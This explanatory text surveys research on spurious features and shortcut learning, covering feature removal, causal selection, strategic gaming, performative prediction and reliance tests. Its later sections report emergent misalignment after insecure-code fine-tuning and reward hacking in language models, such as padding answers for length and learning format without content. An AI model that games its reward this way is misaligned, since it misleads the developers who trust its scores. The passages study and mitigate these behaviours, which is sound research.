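The decomposition compares a fitted model with an averaged version of itself. A developer who deletes an input normally refits the model, and the new model may also use the remaining features differently. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this change alone can raise the error.

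Khani and Liang study linear regression in which the core features exactly determine both the label and the spurious feature. This setup rules out the two usual explanations for a loss of accuracy, which the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work lists as uninformative core features and removal methods that damage the core features. The regression is overparameterized, with more features than training cases, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to.

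In one of their examples, with invented medical names for the variables, a severity score is twice the sum of a patient's opacity, fever and cough, each measured as a difference from its typical value. The spurious feature is a ward code equal to opacity plus twice the fever minus twice the cough. The only training patient has an opacity of 1 and typical fever and cough, so the code is 1 and the score is 2.

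Without the code, the model must give opacity a weight of 2. With the code, it can give opacity and the code a weight of 1 each, which fits equally well and lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Since the code is itself a combination of the three measurements, relying on it gives fever and cough weights that the training data never justified:

| | Opacity | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
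| Model without the code | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with the code, in effect | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Removing the code therefore increases the error for patients with unusual fever and reduces it for patients with an unusual cough. If fever and cough are uncorrelated, removal raises the average error when the variance of fever is more than three times that of cough.

In general, let $g$ be what the feature adds to the prediction, compared with the model refitted without it, and let $t$ be the label minus that refitted model's prediction. Keeping the feature gives a lower error when

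$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] < 2\,\mathbb{E}[g\,t]$$

Whether deletion helps again depends on how the variation that the feature causes compares with twice a measure of how well that variation tracks the label. Here, both quantities depend entirely on combinations of core features that the training data did not cover, so the developer can't tell from that data whether deletion will help.

Even when the data are balanced, removing a spurious feature can lower or raise error. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the spurious feature equals 1 in every training and test case, while the label is 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, so the feature alone doesn't help predict the label. Deleting it still changes the predictions, and the total squared error on two test cases falls from 1.89 to 1. For another pair of test cases with the same feature values and labels, the error can rise from 0.44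 to 1. Khani and Liang prove that such reversals are possible for almost any combination of feature values and labels.

They found similar effects in neural networks. One network, trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, judged whether the person wore lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it |
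|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings feature lowered average accuracy by one percentage point but raised accuracy by 26 points for people who wore only earrings. It also protected the network against changes in that feature. When the team gave each photograph whichever earrings value was worse for the prediction, the network that used the feature fell to 66.7% accuracy.

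In a test on toxic comments, replacing identity terms such as "gay" with a placeholder lowered accuracy by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and raised it by 19 points on harmless ones. Some of the accuracy was lost because the terms carry real information, since the same remark can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. Some was lost because the test labels are biased, such as one that marks "username is gay" as toxic.

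In an experiment with handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew. This fits the theory, because a larger training set covers more combinations of core features. Removing a spurious feature is therefore riskier for a developer with less training data.

### Do models restricted to causes transfer better?

A more drastic policy is to keep only features that cause the label. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this policy on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, such as different population groups, and it tested models on domains absent from training.

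They sorted the features using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them. For diabetes, these were education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- **Arguably causal** features include the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. Obesity can lead to diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
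- **Anti-causal** features are effects of the label. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease, for example.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned a range of methods, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They chose the best model by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all available features were more accurate than models with only causal features, in both the training domains and the new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more from the training domains to the new ones. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains, and reclassifying single features did not change the conclusions. Invariance methods such as IRM did no better than ordinary training on the causal or arguably causal features.

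Defenders of causal selection can appeal to a theorem about the worst case. If the data include all of the label's direct causes, and the label's mechanism stays the same, then a linear model with the causal coefficients satisfies

$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\right]$$

where $Q$ ranges over every distribution that interventions on the features could produce, however large. Using an effect of the label lowers the error under small shifts, but a large enough intervention on that effect can make the error arbitrarily high. On this view, the shifts in the benchmark may simply have been too mild for causal selection to pay off.

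Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its assumptions often hold in data like theirs. The recorded features may omit important causes. For example, they could confidently label only 5 of 7,491 features as causal for hospital mortality. In their simulations, causal features did best only when the shift was strong. They conclude that proponents of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

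This is a fair demand, but the study did not directly test removing spurious features. A designer might well want a model to use many of the features it dropped, such as high blood pressure in diagnosing diabetes. The study shows that discarding everything except known causes substantially hurts performance under the shifts it examined, but not that a model can safely keep relying on a watermark that another hospital may change.

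### How large a shift must be

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives an example in which both sides can be right. The label is the sum of two causes and noise. Two symptoms each equal the label plus further noise, and every noise term has a variance of 1. In the new setting, both causes and the first symptom shift by $t$, while the second symptom keeps the same relation to the label.

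A model that uses only the causes has a squared error of 1, the variance of the label's noise. Adding the stable symptom gives the model a second measurement of the label and cuts the error to 1/2. Adding the unstable symptom as well cuts it to 1/3 if nothing shifts, but the model gives that symptom a weight of 1/3, so a shift of $t$ in it adds $(t/3)^2$ to the error.

| Size of shift $t$ | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
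|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The model with all features is the best of the three for shifts up to about 1.22, and it beats the model with only causes for shifts up to about 2.45. A benchmark with shifts of 2 would therefore reproduce Nastl and Hardt's result, even though removing only the unstable symptom would work better than keeping all features or keeping only causes.

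Finding that symptom is the difficult part. According to Kostin and colleagues, invariance methods often do worse than ordinary training because the training environments may not reveal which features are stable, and because the stable features may predict poorly. In the example, suppose the training data come from two environments that differ only in the first cause. Every set of features that includes this cause then looks invariant. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the feature that all these sets share, which is the first cause. A model with only that feature has an error of $2 + t^2$ in the new setting, which is worse than any model in the table.

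A few labelled cases from the new setting can help choose between candidate models. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that the number required is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the candidates' risks, and that no method can choose reliably with far fewer. Their procedure also needs a minimum number of cases that grows with the number of features. In the example, distinguishing the model with all features from the one with the stable symptom takes about ten times as many cases at a shift of 1.5 as at a shift of 3. Large failures can therefore be detected with relatively few cases, and many cases are needed only when choosing the wrong model would increase the risk slightly.

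### Invariance methods can assume the wrong structure

Whether to remove a feature also depends on why it predicts the label. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) consider a model that diagnoses a thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Body mass index (BMI) affects both the disease and the ECG. A developer might see BMI as a source of shortcuts and either leave it out or train the model so that its internal features carry no information about it.

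In this case, either including BMI or leaving it out can make the model less robust. If the new population has a different distribution of BMI, the selection diagram contains the path $S \rightarrow \text{BMI} \rightarrow \text{disease}$, and the model must use BMI as an input to close it. The same ECG can indicate a different risk of disease at different BMIs, and a model without BMI averages over the mix of BMIs in its training data.

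Suppose instead that the covariate and the disease are linked only through a common cause. If that link varies between populations, using the covariate can make predictions less robust, and invariance methods are the better choice. The method that Blaas and colleagues tested assumes this common-cause structure. It also assumes that the disease is equally common in every population, which is unlikely if the covariate causes the disease and the covariate's distribution varies between populations.

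They simulated the first structure with a yes-or-no covariate that was present in 40% of training cases. When it was present in more than 80% of new cases, the model without the covariate did worse than guessing. The invariance method also fell short of the best achievable accuracy, while the model with the covariate stayed close to it. In a second simulation, where the covariate added little to the ECG-like measurement, all the models performed about equally well. The wrong choice therefore does not always reduce accuracy much, but a developer who applies an invariance method without knowing the causal structure may remove the input that makes the model stable.

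### Other features can encode the deleted one

Deleting a column from a dataset can leave its information in the other columns. If a developer removes the hospital's name, for example, a model may still be able to identify the hospital from the scanner type, image size and patient position. Orange's *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* recommends checking for this by training a model to predict the deleted feature from the remaining ones. In its example, the deleted feature is a person's sex, which the other columns predict with high accuracy.

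A high score in this check means that the information is available, not that the model uses it. A low score is more reassuring when the classifier is more capable, because a simple one may miss a pattern that a large network can find. Even a simple classifier could usually still identify the hospital from Bouaziz and Chebouba's X-ray network after they tried to remove that information.

Khani and Liang's procedure, robust self-training, uses the model with the spurious feature to label a large set of unlabelled cases. It then trains a second model without the feature on these labels and the original ones. They prove that in their linear setting, with enough unlabelled cases, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the severity example, the second model would learn weights of 2, 2 and −2 for opacity, fever and cough.

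This is useful if the feature will be missing in deployment or somebody might tamper with it. It does not help patients with an unusual cough, because the second model predicts their scores just as badly. Real networks did not follow the theory exactly. On the celebrity photographs, the procedure reached an average accuracy of 83.2%, close to that of the network with the earrings feature, and kept nearly all of the improvement for people who wore only earrings.

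### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Models often have several shortcuts, and developers usually know only some of them. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites a finding by Li and co-authors that mitigating one shortcut increases a model's dependence on others. This is known as the Whac-A-Mole effect. In UrbanCars, one of their tests, both the background and an object that tends to appear alongside the car are shortcuts.

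*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified model to explain when this happens. The core feature and each shortcut are cues that point to one of two labels, and they are independent among cases with the same label. Logistic regression then gives each cue a weight equal to its log odds of being right. It is correct when the cues that point to the true label have more total weight than the cues that point to the other label. Removing a shortcut means editing the training cases so that the cue becomes random, which reduces its weight to zero.

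Suppose the core feature is right in 90% of training cases, shortcut A in 95% and shortcut B in 85%. Their weights are 2.2, 2.9 and 1.7. The table shows the totals for cases where the core feature is right.

| Shortcuts that are right | Keep both | Remove B | Remove A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Only A | 3.4 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 1.0 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
| Neither | −2.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

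When shortcut A points to the wrong label, shortcut B and the core feature together outweigh it. After the developer removes B, the core feature alone can't outweigh A, and the model starts to fail on those cases even though its weight on A hasn't changed.

The total for the worst group still rises when the developer removes B, from −2.5 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst group, although it can make the model misclassify another group that it had classified correctly. The model is right in all four groups once the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts, so removing A alone is enough.

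Khani and Liang describe a different mechanism, in which removing one shortcut increases the weight on another. In one of their overparameterized examples, the model fits the training data using two spurious features, each with a weight of 2/3. Deleting one raises the weight on the other to 1. In the celebrity photographs, deleting hair colour as an input lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people who wore only earrings.

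Editing the training data is also risky because an edit meant to replace a background may damage the object. In Alavi's model, the worst group fails when more than about 6% of the edited cases are damaged if the developer has removed only A, or more than 50% if the developer has removed both shortcuts. In a simulation with otherwise noiseless data, one damaged case among 1,000 reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduced this sensitivity.

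These results come from a model in which the cues are independent and the spurious feature is removed completely. When the simulation edited only half of the training cases, 35% of the predicted failures occurred. Alavi also reports that deep networks trained on images showed the predicted pattern of gains and losses.

Developers can easily miss a substitution. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that evaluations of removal methods mainly check whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, not whether it now uses task-relevant features. The model without shortcut B would pass a test that varied only B.

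### Blocking a shortcut during fine-tuning

When an existing model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task, it may be possible to remove a new link to a spurious feature without removing the feature itself. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. One of their cases is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They attribute this to a malicious persona that runs through the training examples and is correlated with the coding task.

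Their method, GRASP, does not need anyone to name the spurious factor in advance:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way and record how each weight matrix changes.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change, given by its top singular vectors $u$ and $v$.
3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, removing that pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$$

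The second round cannot easily increase the model's reliance on the pattern, but it does not remove what the original model had already learned along it. GRASP assumes that the spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the task is varied enough for its own effect to spread over many directions, and that the spurious factor has a stronger effect than the task. If the task produced the strongest pattern, GRASP would keep the model from learning part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it.

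In the insecure-code test, 59.1% of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's answers to general questions were misaligned. With GRASP, none of 800 answers was misaligned, and the model still performed the intended task of producing vulnerable code in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version of GRASP that found the direction from labelled examples reduced misalignment to 1.0% after one pass through the data. Misalignment rose to 9.8% after a second pass because the model had learned to represent the persona along new directions, which is the substitution problem within a single model and for a single factor.

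In a second test, fine-tuning on bad medical advice made 2.7% of a smaller model's coherent answers to general questions misaligned. GRASP reduced this to 0.5% without affecting how closely the model followed the style of its medical training data. Deleting the direction from the model's activations whenever it answered a question reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but lowered its score for following that style from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5.

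The third test used financial advice from Reddit, with right-leaning posts deliberately overrepresented. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, but with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The quality of the financial advice, scored out of 5, fell from 1.69 in the original model to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so most of the loss in quality remained after GRASP had blocked the strongest pattern.

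## When using the feature changes the feature

In the examples so far, the feature changed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a ward moving or a climate warming. A feature can also change because a model uses it. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that parents who learned of this could buy an attic full of unread books. The number of books may have predicted success for decades only because parents had no reason to buy them to influence admissions.

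In a selection diagram, the periods before and after deployment are two environments, and the selection node points into the number of books:

$$S \rightarrow \text{books} \leftarrow \text{home} \rightarrow \text{success}$$

Here "home" stands for whatever leads a family both to own books and to raise successful pupils. As with the floodlit beaches, using the feature opens the path. Data from before deployment can't reveal the problem, however many schools and years they cover, because $S$ has the same value throughout. The 10% ceiling on the billing code's error could also fail if a hospital's income came to depend on the model's diagnoses, because the hospital would then have a reason to fill in the code differently.

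### Changing the feature to get a better decision

Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a game. An institution publishes a classifier $f$, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A person with features $x$ can change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$. If acceptance is worth $B$, the person chooses

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\ \left[B\,f(x') - c(x, x')\right]$$

People the classifier already accepts change nothing. Those it rejects look for the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, and make it if it costs less than $B$.

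Suppose a lender approves applicants who make at least 40 phone calls a month. Call counts are spread evenly from 0 to 80, and before the lender started using them, the applicants who made 40 or more calls were exactly those who would repay. Making an extra call costs \$1 and doesn't affect whether someone repays. If a loan is worth \$5 to each applicant, only those just below the threshold make extra calls, and the lender is wrong about 6% of applicants. If it is worth \$20, everyone who started above 20 calls qualifies, and the lender is wrong about 25%. If it is worth just over \$40, everyone qualifies, and the lender is wrong about half. So a proxy that is safe for small loans can be useless for large ones.

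With loans worth \$20, the lender could anticipate the extra calls and require 60 calls. Only applicants who normally make more than 40 would then find qualifying worthwhile, so nearly every decision would be right again. But creditworthy applicants who normally make 40 to 60 calls would have to spend an average of \$10 on calls they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures a classifier's impact by such costs, and notes that some groups can game a classifier more easily than others.

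Unequal costs also limit how accurate the lender's decisions can be. Suppose half of the applicants can add calls for 50 cents each, regardless of whether they would repay. With a threshold of 60, the lender now accepts those of them who started above 20. With a threshold of 80, the lender keeps out the defaulters but also rejects creditworthy applicants who pay full price for calls. The lender can't get more than 87.5% of decisions right with any threshold.

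### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured these costs with an app that recorded how about 1,500 people in Kenya used their phones. They first paid participants to change single behaviours. They estimated that paying one cent per action would add about 29 outgoing texts a week but only about two outgoing calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

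The team then paid participants based on what a model predicted about them, such as having a high income. Averaged over several such targets, the standard model's typical error was \$3.78 when participants did not know the rule and \$4.64 when they saw it, an increase of 23%.

A second model anticipated the response. If $x$ is a person's natural behaviour, $\beta$ the rewards per action and $C$ the matrix of costs, the model expects the behaviour to become $x + C^{-1}\beta$. It therefore minimizes

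$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta^\top (x + C^{-1}\beta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. With the rule disclosed, this model's error was \$4.13, only 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. For income, it dropped incoming texts and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, but kept most of the weight on calls. In simulations, this worked better than excluding the most changeable features altogether, which also discarded useful information. The phone data predicted income weakly to begin with, explaining about 3% of its variation, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of disclosure than about the value of phone data.

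The cost calculation only approximates how people behave. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites experiments on hiring and medical decisions in which people systematically departed from the response that would have served them best.

### Gaming and real improvement

Not every response to a model is gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a classifier produces as

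$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \text{ after people respond to } f\right] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

A classifier encourages improvement if the changes people make in response to it improve the quality it is meant to predict. Otherwise, it encourages gaming. For example, suppose a company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more become more skilled. But if skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving their skill. The same historical data can fit both explanations.

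Whether rewarding a feature improves the outcome depends on how people change the feature, as well as on whether the feature causes the outcome. Suppose studying increases knowledge and knowledge raises a test score. The score doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding it leads to more knowledge if studying is the easiest way to raise the score. If buying the answers is easier, rewarding the score leads to gaming. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. People's responses can supply some of the evidence. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses them to find out which features affect the label. For example, if parents buy books and their children's results stay the same, the school has evidence that buying books doesn't improve results.

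A model can overestimate an improvement even when the improvement is real. In the anchor regression example, if someone raised $X$, the least-squares model would predict two-thirds more improvement than actually occurred.

### Decisions that change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. The risk of default can rise even if the applicant's features stay the same. The selection node points into the label, so no choice of features can block the path between them.

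Perdomo and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of features and labels that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it helps to produce:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z; \theta)\right]$$

One of their examples, a biased coin, translates easily into loans. Half of the applicants have a spurious feature. Without the bank's influence, 70% of them default, compared with 30% of the others. The model predicts a default rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for applicants with the feature and $0.5 - \theta$ for those without, and the resulting interest rates change the actual default rates to

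$$0.5 \pm (0.2 + 0.25\,\theta)$$

The first model predicts 70% and 30%, but the rates become 75% and 25%. The bank refits the model to these figures, and the rates move to about 76% and 24%. After a few more rounds, predictions and outcomes agree at 76.7% and 23.3%. The final model is performatively stable, meaning refitting it to the data it produces would return the same model. This differs from the kind of stability in the path test.

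The gap between the two groups has grown from 40 to 53 percentage points, so the feature now looks more predictive than it did at the start. The bank caused the increase, but a check on recent data would show only that the predictions are accurate.

The stable model doesn't minimize performative risk. Predicting 90% and 10% would push the actual rates to 80% and 20%, and the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. A bank that cared only about its prediction error would exaggerate the risk of applicants with the feature and cause more of them to default.

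### When retraining settles down

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues call the reaction $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W\left(D(\theta), D(\theta')\right) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

for any two models. The distance $W$ is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

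$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the model or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. More curvature helps because the same change in the data then moves the best model less.

Without the condition, retraining may never settle. If every driver avoids a road when a traffic jam is forecast and takes it when the forecast is clear, each new forecast reverses the last. In a credit simulation where applicants could change three of ten features, retraining settled within a few rounds when changes were difficult and diverged when they were easy.

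Retraining can also allow large errors before it settles. An earlier version of the Kenya study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), simulated a case chosen to show how standard methods fail. The squared error was 0.27 before people reacted to the rule and 3,961 afterwards. One round of retraining reduced it to 626 and two rounds to 8.4, but it took about a thousand rounds to reach 1.9, the error of the rule that anticipated manipulation. Retraining only on the latest data made the rule alternate between two versions. In the 2025 study's simulations, which used the costs measured in Kenya, retraining helped for about four rounds, and then performance began to worsen. For predicting intelligence, performance ended up worse than with no retraining.

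A newer result covers cases where the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. The watch time depends partly on a stable signal $f^*$, such as the video's quality, and partly on the prediction itself. With a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, retraining follows

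$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the signal and $b$ that of the feedback. Unless the first prediction is already the stable one, this converges exactly when $|b| < 1 + \delta$. With $a = 1$, $b = 1.5$ and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With $\delta = 1$ they settle at twice the stable signal, which ranks the videos correctly.

The ranking can go wrong if promotion affects some videos more than others. Each video's prediction then settles at its stable signal divided by $1 + \delta - b$, according to Hardt's formula for that case. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and a feedback $b$ of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.8 and a feedback of 1.2, perhaps because a striking thumbnail makes viewers respond more to promotion. With $\delta = 1$, their predictions settle at 0.67 and 1.0, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first.

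### Training a language model against a reward model

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. People tend to slightly prefer longer answers, partly because these often contain more information, so the reward model learns to favour length.

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality, from 0 to 10, plus half a point per 100 words. If ordinary answers to a question have between 150 and 300 words, length shifts the difference between two scores by at most 0.75 points, so the reward model prefers the worse answer only when the two are close in quality. But a language model trained to raise the score can learn to write much longer answers. An answer padded to 2,000 words gets 10 points for length, as many as a perfect answer gets for quality. A test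 on ordinary answers is unlikely to reveal this, because almost none of them are that long.

The applicants in the loan example stop calling when another call isn't worth making. A language model faces almost no penalty for extra words unless the developer adds one. The model also doesn't need to know the scoring rule, since training reinforces whatever scored well.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Standard training doubled the model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). Training with a correction for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the score on a test of chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8, an improvement at least comparable to that of standard training. The model therefore didn't need the extra length to improve.

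A model can exploit format in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes training runs in which the reward for correct formatting reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Sometimes the cause is a bug in the program that reads the answers, but sometimes the model has learned the format without any content. The collection recommends rewarding the format only when the answer is correct.

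How far training exploits a bias seems to depend on how easily the language model can produce the favoured pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which produced the favoured wording in 100% of attempts, the favoured tone in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but a rigid format in only 66%. In one training run, training also exploited the format bias least. This supports the explanation, but it compares only four biases in one model, and a more capable model might produce the format easily.

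Correcting a single bias in a reward model may not be enough. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases towards length, overconfidence and agreement with the user across five current reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others. It also warns that penalizing length in every answer can remove useful content.

### Deliberate attack

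Loan applicants want approval, and a creditworthy applicant and the lender both gain from it. An attacker gains from the model's mistakes and can choose which cases to attack, so average accuracy says little about the danger. What matters is the cheapest change that flips the output:

$$m(x) = \min_{x'}\ \left\{c(x, x') : f(x') \neq f(x)\right\}$$

In the two-cue example, the fitted classifier always followed the spurious cue. An attacker needs to change only that cue to change the prediction, even if the cue is right 95% of the time when nobody interferes.

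Removing a shortcut can make an attack easier. In the example with a core feature and shortcuts A and B, suppose all three point to the true label and the attacker can't alter the core feature. If the model uses both shortcuts, the attacker must change both to flip the output. After the developer removes B, changing A is enough. If the developer removes A instead, changing B doesn't flip the output.

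Some changes defeat the attacker's purpose. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer can easily reword the message, but removing the link makes the message useless. A filter that relies on the link is therefore harder to evade than one that relies on the wording.

### Which features resist these pressures

People have little reason to game a feature when altering it takes more effort or money than they would gain, so the developer has to compare what it takes with the largest benefit that a decision could bring. For an attacker, the developer has to compare it with the attacker's resources, which may be much larger than that benefit. A feature that is hard for people to alter may also be easy for a language model, which can produce 2,000 words of confident prose in seconds.

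People may also fail to game a feature because they don't know that the model uses it. When participants in Kenya knew only what the app was meant to predict, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the direction the rule rewarded. But they had only a week for each challenge, and borrowers who apply repeatedly can learn from the results. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile because information leaks and outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise assumes that people will try to manipulate a classifier they can't see. Secrecy also gives no protection against a system trained on the model's scores.

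The most durable protection against people gaming a model comes from using features that affect the outcome, provided that changing a feature doesn't shift the prediction more than it shifts the outcome. An applicant who pays off other debts to get a loan may become more likely to repay it. Most spurious features lack this property. If a model predicts a child's school performance from the number of books at home, for example, buying books and storing them in the attic changes the prediction without teaching the child anything.

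None of these properties prevents a decision from changing the outcome. Nobody can alter their date of birth, but if a bank charges more interest to people born in certain months, more of them may default.

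## Deciding whether to keep, correct or remove a feature

A feature can predict the label in the training data without affecting the model's output, so a developer has to find out how much the model relies on a suspected shortcut before deciding what to do about it.

### Measuring reliance

The most direct test changes only the suspected feature and records how the output moves, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the laterality markers on X-rays. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate such a test for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second of two sentences, and writes each one as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. The method keeps the patterns that go along with a label in the training data, then tests reliance in two steps:

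1. Take texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label it usually goes with. Check whether the classifier gives them that label more often than it does for texts without the pattern.
2. Have a language model edit the pattern out while preserving the correct label, and measure how far the classifier's probability for the usual label falls.

On a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the second step confirmed that BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten patterns and that its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly linked to contradiction in the data. On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect, even though they predicted the label well. This is plausible because an edit that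 preserves a review's sentiment has to express it in other words, and a classifier that relies on sentiment will give the same answer.

The method can find only shortcuts that a short program can express, so it misses ones such as a topic or a writing style. If a text contains several suspected patterns, the edit usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. The edits also don't always preserve the correct label. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 did.

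A feature that affects every pixel of an image, such as the scanner used, is harder to change on its own. A developer can instead choose test cases in which the feature isn't correlated with the label. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. The networks identified the scanner model perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When the team matched fracture patients with other patients by age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.67. Matching on the scanner, department and other hospital variables as well lowered it to 0.52, about chance. Another team's network, trained on images cropped to the hip joint, stayed at 0.99 after matching, but that team had recorded fewer variables, and matching can't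 remove the influence of unrecorded ones.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for locating the parts of an image involved in a shortcut. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognize the suspected attribute. For each network, OSCAR ranks the regions of the image by their estimated contribution to the output. It then measures how closely the tested network's ranking follows the attribute network's, after controlling for the balanced network's ranking.

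In one test of OSCAR, a patient's sex matched the presence of fluid around the lungs in 99.5% of the training X-rays. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as the team balanced the training data. Using OSCAR's contribution maps to weaken the suspect regions raised one network's accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75% on photographs of faces. On chest X-rays, it raised accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it slightly in another. OSCAR requires aligned images and contribution maps that are faithful to the network. Because it averages over a dataset, it can also miss a shortcut that affects only some patients.

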